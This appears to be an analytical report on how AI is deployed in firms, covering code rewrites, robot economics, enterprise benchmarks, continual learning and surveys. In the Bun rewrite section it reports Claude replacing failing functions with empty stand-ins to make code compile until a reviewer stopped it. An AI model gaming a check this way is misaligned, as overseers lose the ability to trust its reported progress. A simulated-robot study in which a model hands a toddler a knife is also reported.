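### Two rewrites with a finished program to copy

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once under one engineer's supervision and produced a working version in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

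Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three files. It then translated all 1,448 files, and two other copies of Claude checked each piece of code for errors. None of the translated code worked at first, and a later step exposed about 16,000 errors from the compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run. Claude worked through these and then through the failing tests. In the first two days of full test runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

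Bun's existing tests made this possible. They are written in TypeScript, so they run the same whichever language Bun uses. A full run on one system makes nearly 1.4 million checks. The target was also unusually exact, because the new program had to do whatever the old one did. When a copy of Claude needed to know how Bun should treat an odd input, it could find the answer in the Zig code. Bun's developers had already made, and written down, most of the small judgements that Patel thought would defeat an AI worker.

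Tests and a clear target were still not enough. When told to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the stand-ins stopped within hours. Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

The finished version passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that both checked a result and added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust removes it from the version that goes to users, so the file was never added. The debugging version kept the line and worked. This small distribution shift between testing and use got past one of the most thorough sets of tests a firm is likely to have.

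The 11 days also cover only the work before Sumner merged the code into the main project. Eleven rounds of security review followed, and in July the Rust version was still available to the public only as a preview. Anthropic had been shipping it inside Claude Code since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed", which is a good result for a replacement of this size.

GitHub took longer over a similar job, moving the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team replaced one piece at a time, in 128 sets of changes, and ran old and new code together so it could keep releasing updates. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026)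 says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Quoted in Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026), Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, whereas a single developer did most of this rewrite in a few months.

Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The AI use cost about 15 cents per line of new code, compared with roughly 21 cents for Bun. Neither figure includes salaries. The sets of changes at GitHub also averaged more than 6,000 lines, which is a lot for colleagues to review.

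Both accounts come from companies that sell the AI they used. Anthropic owns Bun, Sumner works there, and the project used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. GitHub used Copilot to rewrite Copilot. The estimates of how long people would have taken are engineers' guesses, and METR found engineers' guesses to be badly wrong. For Bun, such an error hardly matters. Even if Sumner's estimate of three engineer-years were ten times too high, the work would still have taken one person about 110 days without AI.

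The contrast with METR's first trial supports the idea that existing tests and a precise target make AI easier to deploy, but does not prove it, because the models also improved a great deal between early 2025 and May 2026. A fair comparison would give the same model a rewrite and a set of ordinary requests from the same project. No one has run that comparison yet. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's test of its own office work, in which agents also did better when the aim was clear.

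A firm with an old system that works and records of its inputs and outputs already has behaviour for AI to reproduce and tests to check the result. Rewriting a payroll program that staff are afraid to change may therefore be a better first project than building a new service for customers, for which the firm would have to invent every rule.

### Robots that can do the work but cost too much

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) rates how well current robots can perform the tasks that make up US jobs. It finds that they can do three-quarters of physical tasks, which account for 34% of all working hours. But they can do most of these only in limited settings, and they are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3% of job tasks.

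The index covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a South Korean news report. It separates settings designed for robots, such as assembly lines, from fairly orderly ones, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as public roads. A robot that manages a task only on an assembly line still counts as able to do it. The three-quarters figure is therefore much closer to a benchmark score than to a success rate in ordinary workplaces, and the difference in robots' performance between settings is a rough measure of how badly they generalise.

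Cost currently limits the use of robots more than capability does. Even if robots could suddenly do every physical task, using them at today's prices would make sense for few employers. Anthropic assumes that robot prices will keep falling by about 3% a year, and calculates that robots would then take 40 years to become competitive on 10% of tasks. Prices would by then be about 30% of today's. A 20% price cut, which would take about seven years, would raise the competitive share to only about 0.8% of working time.

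That makes price the main bottleneck in physical work, but better generalisation would also make robots cheaper to use. A robot can weld, for example, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. A single robot that could do the whole job could spread its price over many tasks.

The index estimates what robots can do but does not observe any particular workplace. Google DeepMind worked with Mercedes-Benz to test a robot on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots on 10 November, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the trial. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and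 put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. If the 96% success rate came from 50 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. If each attempt was a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time. If each attempt was a whole container, one container in 25 would need correcting. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes a reader who pointed out that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line.

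The same article reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts (up from 0% for the previous model), moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% (up from 0%). Progress is fast, but the model that scores 96% on metal brackets still fails with a brush about half the time. A car factory is orderly and handles the same few parts every day, so a firm with more varied work should expect lower figures until it has run its own trial.

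A simulation shows more clearly how much changes when a model has to act in a physical space. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers built the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home. But because the models and situations stayed the same and only the form changed, the study is a better-controlled demonstration of a generalisation failure than any of the field studies.

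### Where the shortfalls came from

The February 2026 review compares what people expected of AI with what they got, in software and in medicine.

| Setting | Expected or reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers, own projects | 24% less time | 19% more time |
| Hired developers, one set task | About 35% gain, by their own estimate | 56% less time |
| Doctors' notes | 5 minutes saved per visit | Under 1 minute saved per note |
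| Sepsis alerts | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | AUROC of 0.63 |
| Cancer treatment advice | Up to 96% agreement with doctors | 48.9% agreement |

The last row concerns IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system from before the current language models. IBM's 96% was for lung cancer, and the 48.9% comes from a Korean study of colon cancer, so the two are not directly comparable. Agreement in Korea rose to 65.8% when researchers also counted treatments that Watson had listed only "for consideration", so about 17 points of the difference depended on how agreement was defined. Korean guidelines and insurance rules explain some of the rest, and Watson could not be expected to account for them unless somebody supplied them.

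*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* attributes the shortfalls to tools that fit badly into people's work, time spent checking output, and promises based on different measures from those used in the studies. The importance of these causes varies by industry. Wong and colleagues' finding that the sepsis model was inaccurate didn't depend on anyone using it, so the fault lay in the model or in Epic's original evaluation. Much of the shortfall with the scribes came from doctors leaving them switched off, whereas METR's developers used their tools too readily. The members of the public in Oxford used the tools normally, and the main problem lay in their conversations with them.

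In a study of 5,172 customer support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, and the newer and less skilled workers gained most. The most experienced gained little, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. METR's first trial recruited experts in their own codebases, the kind of people who have least to gain. A firm that tests a tool on its best staff could reject one that would help its other staff.

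Some harms appear too late for most trials to detect. The review cites an experiment in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had not. If staff lose skills in the same way, fewer of them may be able to spot the AI's mistakes after a year.

The review is a useful check on vendors' claims, but its purpose was to document a gap, and the tools in its main examples date from 2025 or earlier. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot came after the review. The AI doesn't seem to have fallen short of the engineers' expectations in either rewrite, though Sumner at first expected the attempt to fail.

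### Why cases do not add up to a failure rate

The share of failures in studies like these mostly reflects what people choose to publish, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often AI projects fail. Suppose firms start 1,000 projects and 100 of them fail. If researchers write up half of the failures, because they are surprising, but only one in 20 of the successes, readers will see 50 failures and 45 successes, an apparent failure rate of 53% when the real rate is 10%. Company blogs have the opposite bias. If they describe one in five successes and one in 100 failures, readers will see 180 successes and one failure.

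The studies also differ in what counts as failure. A sepsis model can fail by missing patients, an AI scribe by saving less time than its maker promised, and a robot by costing more than a worker. The cases come from different periods too. The Thai clinics used an image classifier from before 2020, and GitHub used the agents of 2026.

Firms could solve most of the selective reporting problem by registering every AI project at the start, along with the result they hoped for. Hoeffding's inequality applies to projects as well as to test items, so an investigator who followed up 185 randomly chosen projects from the register could estimate the overall failure rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Medicine already has such registers for clinical trials because medical researchers also used to publish favourable results selectively.

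## Adaptation studies: what it takes to fit a general model to one firm

A hospital that silences some of a sepsis model's alerts is adapting a general product to local conditions. The Bun project also adapted a general model when Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust. If a few pages of instructions are enough to make a model useful at a firm, the model mostly lacked information. But if every firm needs its own engineering project, the local tasks Patel describes add a real cost, whatever the model scores on a benchmark.

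### Four ways to adapt a model

The cheapest way to adapt a general model to a firm is to give it documents and instructions, which changes only the text it reads. If a firm has too many documents for that, software can search them and pass on the relevant parts (retrieval-augmented generation). The main cost is staff time, because somebody has to write down rules that exist only in people's heads and update them when they change. Good instructions can help a great deal. In *FDE-Gym*, a benchmark of customer projects where a score of 1 matches an expert's solution, the three leading agents averaged 0.45 with only the customer's request and 0.76 when the instructions explained the real problem and its rules.

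Engineers can also improve the scaffold by connecting the model to the firm's databases, limiting what it may change and adding steps that check its work, though the firm then has to maintain this software. In EnterpriseClawBench, a bad scaffold cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about a quarter. A better scaffold can save work. In a bank's trial of software for rewriting internal procedures, staff estimated that drafts of the same seven documents needed an average of 10.4 hours of editing each with the first version and 2.9 with the second.

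Further training on a firm's own data changes the model's weights, its adjustable numbers. Training on CoreCraft tasks improved a model's performance at the same simulated retailer, but writing 1,000 such tasks can cost up to $2 million. A firm that later switches to a better model has to repeat the training. Training can also fail without anyone noticing. *FDE-Gym* cites another benchmark, *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, which found cases where every check passed but the trained model was no better than the original.

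The last option is a forward-deployed engineer, whom a vendor sends to work inside the customer's organisation. The engineer may use all three of the other methods, and may also persuade the customer to build something different. This takes time from skilled engineers and the customer's staff. It is also the hardest method to evaluate, because the engineer's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that changes during the project.

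### How FDE-Gym hides the real problem

*FDE-Gym*, published in October 2026, puts an AI agent in the engineer's place. Industry experts turned real projects from China, Singapore and the United States into 20 simulated customers in 18 sectors, including banking, healthcare and construction. They then changed key facts, such as which rule was out of date or who knew the answer, to make 95 tasks in all.

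The agent gets a copy of the customer's production system, some documents and a staff directory. It can send messages to simulated employees, who follow scripts so that every agent meets the same people. Some employees are mistaken, some are away, and all have limited patience. When the agent has finished, the evaluators run its system unchanged on data it has not seen, and measure the result by the customer's own business metric:

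uplift = (agent's result − unchanged system's result) / (expert's result − unchanged system's result)

Suppose the old system recovers $100,000 a month, the expert's recovers $200,000 and the agent's recovers $170,000. The agent achieves $70,000 of the expert's $100,000 gain, so the uplift is 0.7. The evaluators then subtract a penalty for the employees' time, which covers messages, trial runs and days of waiting. If the penalty is 0.14, the final score is 0.56. If the system causes a serious incident, such as an unauthorised action, any gain counts as zero. A task counts as resolved if the score is at least 0.8 and there was no serious incident.

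The experiment varies how much the agent knows at the start. At the most informative level, the instructions state the problem, the rules and the scoring method. The next level states the problem but leaves out the rules. The third gives only a vague request that points in the right direction. At the last level, the agent gets the original request from the sponsor, the manager who commissioned the work, which may be aimed at the wrong problem. Everything else stays the same, so a difference in scores shows how much the missing information affected performance.

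### The drilling company

In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company wants a generative AI success story for the November board meeting. The vice president asks for a daily summary email and a chat box called "Ask your wells", and adds that the system for classifying downtime is already in place and outside the project.

The company is losing money through that system. When a contractor causes drilling to stop, the company can claim a credit. A keyword-search script identifies which stoppages were the contractor's fault, but it gets some of them wrong. As a result, at least one line of every monthly claim is disputed, which suspends the credit for the whole month.

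An agent could deliver the email and the chat box on time, pass every functional test and still recover nothing. To recover anything, it has to question the project's scope, find the contract rule that decides who is responsible, confirm its reading of that rule with the cost engineer, and get the change approved by someone who is unavailable that week. The evaluators test the finished system on 90 drilling reports.

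If a hypothetical monthly claim has 40 lines and the script gets each one right 95% of the time, only 13% of claims would contain no errors. At 99% accuracy, 67% would. That four-point gain would look minor on a benchmark, but it would let the company collect its credit about five times as often.

### What the agents delivered

The table shows average scores on the 20 original tasks, before the experts changed any facts. A negative score means the customer would have been better off without the agent.

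| Model | Problem and rules | Problem only | Vague request | Sponsor's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.11 | −0.11 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

For the three leading models, leaving out the rules lowered the score by 0.28 on average, and making the request vague or misleading lowered it by only another 0.04. The team had expected agents to struggle most with such requests, but an agent that starts asking about rules may also find out what the customer really needs.

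Given only the sponsor's request, Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.56 across all 95 tasks and resolved 14 of them. Sonnet 5.5 had a lower average, 0.49, but resolved 15. Five of the 13 configurations resolved none. The tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The leading agents asked 10 to 12 questions per task and obtained 72% to 85% of the key facts that employees held. In the 73 cases where one of these agents obtained every key fact, its system reached an uplift of 0.8 only 27 times. The agents were therefore weak both at discovering unwritten rules and at building a good system from what they knew. Either weakness could be a generalisation failure, because the answers were available, but confirming that would require results from human engineers who started with the same request, which the team is still collecting.

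The number of resolved tasks depends heavily on how much is deducted from the score for using employees' time. Before this deduction, Opus 5.5's systems scored at least 0.8 on 40 tasks instead of 14. The experts who wrote the scenarios set the deductions, and nobody told the agents that asking questions would lower their scores. A customer who doesn't mind answering a dozen questions would therefore be happier with Opus 5.5 than its 14 resolved tasks suggest.

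Weak models left customers worse off. The systems that Mistral Small 4 built did so on 51 of the 95 tasks, even before the charge. Spending more did not guarantee a better score either. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.24 per run and scored 0.37, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $1.54 and scored 0.19.

All the models used the same basic scaffold, and scripted employees are more predictable than real ones. But *FDE-Gym* cites a similar benchmark where the gap was also wide. Agents built customer-service systems for a client, and the best agent's system passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for an expert's.

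### Testing a model on a bank's own work

A firm can't rely on a simulated customer to decide whether a system is good enough for its own staff. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a method for making that decision. The paper describes two gaps between a benchmark and a deployment. A public benchmark has to suit every organisation, so it can't test a model with one firm's documents, policies and reviewers. Firms that measure quality themselves rarely turn the results into a case about value and risk that a committee can act on.

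To close the first gap, the firm fixes the whole configuration, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the people who review its work. Experts write reference answers for a sample of the firm's own tasks, and practitioners grade the system's output without knowing who or what produced it. To save their time, a second AI model can grade everything while people grade a random subset:

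corrected score = AI grader's average on all outputs − (AI grader's average on the subset − people's average on the subset)

If the AI grader passes 90% of all outputs, but passes 92% of the subset that people also graded while people pass 80%, the corrected score is 90% minus the 12-point gap, or 78%. This correction could have helped with the Remote Labor Index's overgenerous judge, because it relies on people grading a sample of the current system's work.

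To close the second gap, the business and risk teams set two thresholds for each measure before they see any results. If the system misses the lower threshold on any measure, they reject it. If it passes the higher threshold on every measure, they can expand its use. Otherwise, they can use it with extra review. They apply the thresholds to the pessimistic end of each result's margin of error, so a lucky result on a small sample should not get a system approved.

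A global bank tried the method on three kinds of work. When Gemini 2.5 drafted sections of credit memos, 1.6% of its sentences lacked support in the permitted sources, well below the 5% limit, and the text used 88% of the passages it cited. Llama 4 did worse on both measures, at 3.2% and 76%, but it caught 95% of breaches of the bank's credit policy, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5. Which model ranked higher overall depended on how much weight the bank gave to each kind of error.

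Staff estimated that rewriting the seven procedure documents by hand would have taken 25 hours each, compared with 2.9 hours to edit the second version's drafts. Nobody timed the work or checked whether the rewrites had dropped a regulatory step. In the third trial, on financial controls, grading was unfinished, but setting the thresholds had already shown that the original design had the model grading itself.

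These results are encouraging but don't meet the method's own standard, because the bank recorded no sample sizes or margins of error and its graders were not always blind to the source. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and present the trial as evidence that firms can use the method.

Their model of financial value needs more care. It adds up the staff time saved, then subtracts costs and the expected loss from errors that reviewers miss. They estimate the risk of such an error as

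risk = share of unsupported sentences × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

But the formula's first term is a rate per sentence, while the loss is applied per memo, so the formula undercounts errors. Suppose a firm writes 1,000 memos a year, each with 50 sentences, and 1.6% of sentences are unsupported. Reviewers catch 70% of these, and each one they miss costs $1,000. The formula gives 4.8 missed errors a year, costing $4,800. Counting every sentence gives 240, costing $240,000. If AI cuts the work from five hours per memo to two, at $100 an hour, the firm saves $300,000 a year. Subtracting the cost of the 240 errors leaves $60,000 before running costs.

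Shortening the review could eliminate even that gain. If reviewers spent one hour instead of two and caught only half the errors, the savings and the losses would both rise to $400,000. Ali and colleagues are right to insist that firms measure how many errors reviewers catch, for example by planting some. Their printed formula also subtracts review time twice, so a firm that adopts it should remove one deduction.

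### Whether expert judgement carries over

A test like the bank's needs expert answers and grades. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that this kind of judgement is costly and seldom carries over from one firm to another. When people review an AI system's output, they produce the kind of difficult cases that public benchmarks lack, but those cases don't easily apply elsewhere, so each firm pays to solve much the same problem alone.

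The paper provides some evidence about the cost, using data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. More than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that difficult judgement is scarce, though it doesn't show what reviewing costs inside a firm.

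The paper does not measure how well judgements carry over. The altered tasks in *FDE-Gym* offer indirect evidence that they may carry over poorly, because a leading model's scores for the same customer typically varied by 0.34 to 0.44 when the key facts changed. But the experts chose those changes to stop agents from reusing a solution, so real firms may have more in common than these tasks do.

Newer models are a more serious challenge to the value of custom work. With only the sponsor's request, GPT-5.5 scored 0.06 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.33. That gain of 0.27 points is 60% of the 0.45 points GPT-5.5 gained from full instructions, which raised its score to 0.51. Opus 5.5 did slightly better without the instructions than GPT-5.5 did with them, so a firm that had spent months writing instructions for GPT-5.5 might have done as well by waiting for Opus 5.5.

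However, the instructions still added 0.40 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 0.27 to Opus 5.5's. A more capable model can find more of the rules by itself, but it does better when somebody has already written them down.

Custom work that makes up for a weakness in the model loses its value sooner than expert test cases do. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra soon did unprompted something similar to what an elaborate harness had made older models do. A firm can reuse its test cases on the next model, and Ali and colleagues treat any change of model as a reason to repeat the evaluation. An expert judgement that is no use to another firm may therefore recover its cost over several generations of models, which is a good reason to invest in test cases before an elaborate scaffold.

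### Learning that persists after release

An employee needs fewer instructions over time because they remember earlier ones. The equivalent in AI is continual learning, which is learning that persists from work done after a model's release. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses it as an update:

(new weights, new notes) = U(old weights, old notes, experience)

Notes are whatever the scaffold stores outside the model, such as facts and procedures. Experience includes feedback, and U is the update method. The 2026 results below come from agents that changed only their notes.

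An agent with a memory may do well simply because its model was good to begin with. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system on the same cases with and without its memory of earlier ones:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If memory raises a score from 40 to 55 out of 100, the gain is 25% of the 60 points that were still available. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a shop's database, which has unhelpful table names and lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers this needs fewer searches for later questions, until the shop reorganises the database halfway through and some of what the agent remembers becomes wrong.

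Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain across six such tasks, 25.4% with its full history in context, and gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, at about $18 per run, but only 8.6% with an elaborate memory system called ACE, at about $63 per run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history in context beats dedicated memory systems, although one of them, Mem0, matched it with GPT-5.4. This method works for dozens of cases, but a year of invoices might not fit in the context window.

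These results from June 2026 support Patel's view that models learned poorly on the job. They don't show how far the models were behind people, because the maximum is a perfect score, which even a quick human learner might not reach.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a larger benefit. With Mistral Large as its model, the agent succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often when it saved outcomes and corrections from its work as when it used a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. Corrections that a firm's staff make anyway can therefore help an agent improve, even if nobody changes the model's weights.

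*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer professional projects. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels that build on one another. In one task, an agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chips, then tests them, adapts them, checks security and writes a notice for customers. With a hint and a second attempt after each failure, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

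The 47.7% figure understates how often agents pass the levels they reach, because an agent that fails a level also forfeits the later ones. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete about 24% of tasks and pass about 46% of levels, close to the actual result. The test also has no run without memory, so it can't show how much of the success came from learning. The hint and second attempt added a median of 5.3 points across 17 configurations, but some of that gain may come from the extra try alone. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is better designed to measure learning, because it compares agents that work through 100 related tasks in sequence with agents that do each task independently.

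### Forgetting and misleading notes

Training a model on new material can make it worse at tasks it could already do, because old and new skills share the same weights. Research in 1989 showed this effect in neural networks, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. A firm that trains a model on insurance claims should still check that the model can write letters as well as before.

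Agents that change only their notes avoid this problem but have others. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that if all tasks share one memory, a rule learned from one kind of programming error can end up in the instructions for another. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong. As a safeguard, *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) proposes letting only a separate agent, which probes the working environment, write to the memory.

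There is also a trade-off between keeping old lessons and learning new ones. Asawa and colleagues measured how well an agent carried lessons over by its performance immediately after conditions changed, and how well it adapted by its improvement afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing, so its gains came from repeated practice under the same conditions. A firm whose rules change every month may therefore need a different kind of memory from one whose rules last for years.

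The best amount of memory also depends on the model. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) draws on hundreds of records of agents at work, including an agent that IBM uses in its products. The agents seldom failed for lack of knowledge. They could use a tool but missed some pages of its results, or had information about a user's contacts but picked the wrong one. Notes about these mistakes helped, but condensing the notes into a checklist lost most of the benefit. A firm that changes models may therefore have to adjust how much its agent remembers, even if every lesson in the notes is still correct.

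## Surveys: what practitioners and firms say holds deployment back

Surveys gather views on what makes it hard to fit a general model to one firm from the people who do that work, and they cover far more firms than researchers could visit. But respondents report symptoms. A manager may know that an agent kept getting invoices wrong without knowing whether the model, the data or the instructions caused the errors.

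### What the builders of working agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on 86 systems in production or in a pilot, and concluded that reliability was the biggest difficulty in developing agents.

That conclusion is based on only 29 of the survey's 306 respondents, those who had deployed systems and answered the optional question ranking their challenges. Eleven of them (37.9%) put "core technical performance" first. Allowing for sampling error, the share among similar practitioners could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%.

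It is unclear whether those 11 people had generalisation failure in mind. The category includes correct behaviour in "diverse and unpredictable environments", which is close to generalisation, but also serving more users, responding quickly and saving computing power. Elsewhere, Pan and colleagues follow an engineering standard and define reliability as the probability of running without failure for a given period in a specified environment. By that definition, an agent that gets an invoice right on Monday and the same invoice wrong on Tuesday is unreliable. The closest item on the list to distribution shift is drift, where the data or the task changes over time, but it belongs to a different category, "data and model integrity".

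The grouping also affects which category ranks first. Five respondents put compliance and user trust first, and one put governance first. That leaves 12 who chose either data and model integrity or system integration and testing. If the survey had combined those two categories, they would have ranked first, with 12 votes to the current leader's 11.

In the interviews, teams gave more detail about causes. Seven teams had too few tests for their agent and relied on experts to review its work while they built more. Five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when a task combined different kinds of data. Five had to restrict the agent because of older software and security rules. Some teams had more than one of these problems. The increase in errors on complex tasks is a weakness of the model. The shortage of tests is partly a model weakness too, because a team could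 manage with fewer tests if it could predict how the agent would handle a new case. The restrictions due to older software and security rules are an integration problem.

### Agents on a short lead

Among 60 deployed systems, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% for fewer than five. Engineers in 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another diagnoses faults in computer systems but can't change anything, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team kept the agent away from live systems.

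These limits fit the claim that models generalise poorly, because a fixed route keeps an agent in conditions somebody has tested. But a firm might set the same limits for an agent that generalised perfectly. The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to make a random slip, so an early check is useful even in familiar conditions. However accurate the agent is, a firm may also want a person to approve certain decisions, such as refusing to pay for a treatment.

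The teams also reported these limits in 2025, when many of them were using Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. By the following year, one engineer was supervising up to 64 copies of Claude on the Bun rewrite, though that project had an unusually complete set of tests.

Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break a working agent because engineers have fitted the instructions and tests to the old model's behaviour. One team therefore kept old models running alongside new ones. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study conducted between February and May of that year with people who build software engineering agents, found the same problem. Its participants also struggled to tell whether their agents were working well and to give them unwritten know-how. When an update breaks an agent, the firm's scaffold has failed to carry over to the new model, so a more capable model can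 do worse until engineers adjust the scaffold.

The main results of Pan and colleagues include only respondents who had an agent in use. They leave out firms whose agents could not handle their cases and firms whose lawyers refused permission. The ranking therefore describes what teams still find difficult after overcoming the obstacles that stopped others.

### The 95% failure figure

The best-known statistic about failed AI projects comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops technology for AI agents. Fortune (2025) made the statistic famous on 18 August, reporting that about 5% of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. According to the article, the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 public uses of AI.

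In a February 2026 broadcast, the podcaster Robert Wiblin compared these claims with the report itself, which reports 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that had not run a pilot. 60% had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded.

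The report counted a tool as successful only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, but didn't define "marked" or "sustained". A tool that broke even, or became profitable in its ninth month, counted as a failure. The figure also leaves out general tools such as ChatGPT, which staff at over 90% of the organisations used regularly for work.

Wiblin thinks the 5% probably comes from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three out of 52, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. Roughly ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between 7% and 65%. The report can therefore support the claim that few of these organisations had a custom tool that clearly paid for itself by mid-2025, but it can't establish a failure rate for pilots.

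The report is even less useful for identifying causes. A second Fortune article (2025) reported that executives tended to blame the models' abilities, while the report's explanation was a "learning gap". In Wiblin's summary, one of its main conclusions was that AI tools don't learn, remember or adapt to context. But in its own survey, the main reason given for pilots going no further was unwillingness to adopt new tools. *The Deployment Wall* cites the report, with the larger sample, as evidence that the model isn't the problem, although a tool that can't learn or adapt is very close to what Patel complained about.

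Everyone who wrote the report was working on the kind of agent software it recommends. Fortune noted this incentive but found no sign that it had skewed the results.

Ten weeks later, a report from the Wharton business school found that 75% of enterprises were already seeing a positive return on generative AI, according to *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025). Both findings could be right, because a firm can earn a small return from ordinary chatbots without having a custom tool that markedly affects profit.

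### Widespread use, small effects

A much larger survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys and a university ran the Australian one. They confirmed respondents' positions instead of paying anonymous volunteers. Overall, 69% of firms were using AI (78% in the United States), yet 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years.

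The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. Executives chose from five bands, and the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and any gain above 5% as 7.5%. If 11% of firms noticed an effect, the average among them was about 2.6%, net of the few losses. A firm that had doubled its sales per employee would count as 7.5%, so the average could understate rare but very large gains. But nine firms in ten had noticed no effect, so it would take many such gains to change the overall result.

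Light use may explain much of this. A firm counted as a user if it used any one technology from a list that included robots and image processing, and only 41% of firms used language models to write text. The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their output during that time, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%. Staff may use it more than executives do. The survey can't show whether people used AI so little because it disappointed them or because nobody had adapted their work to it.

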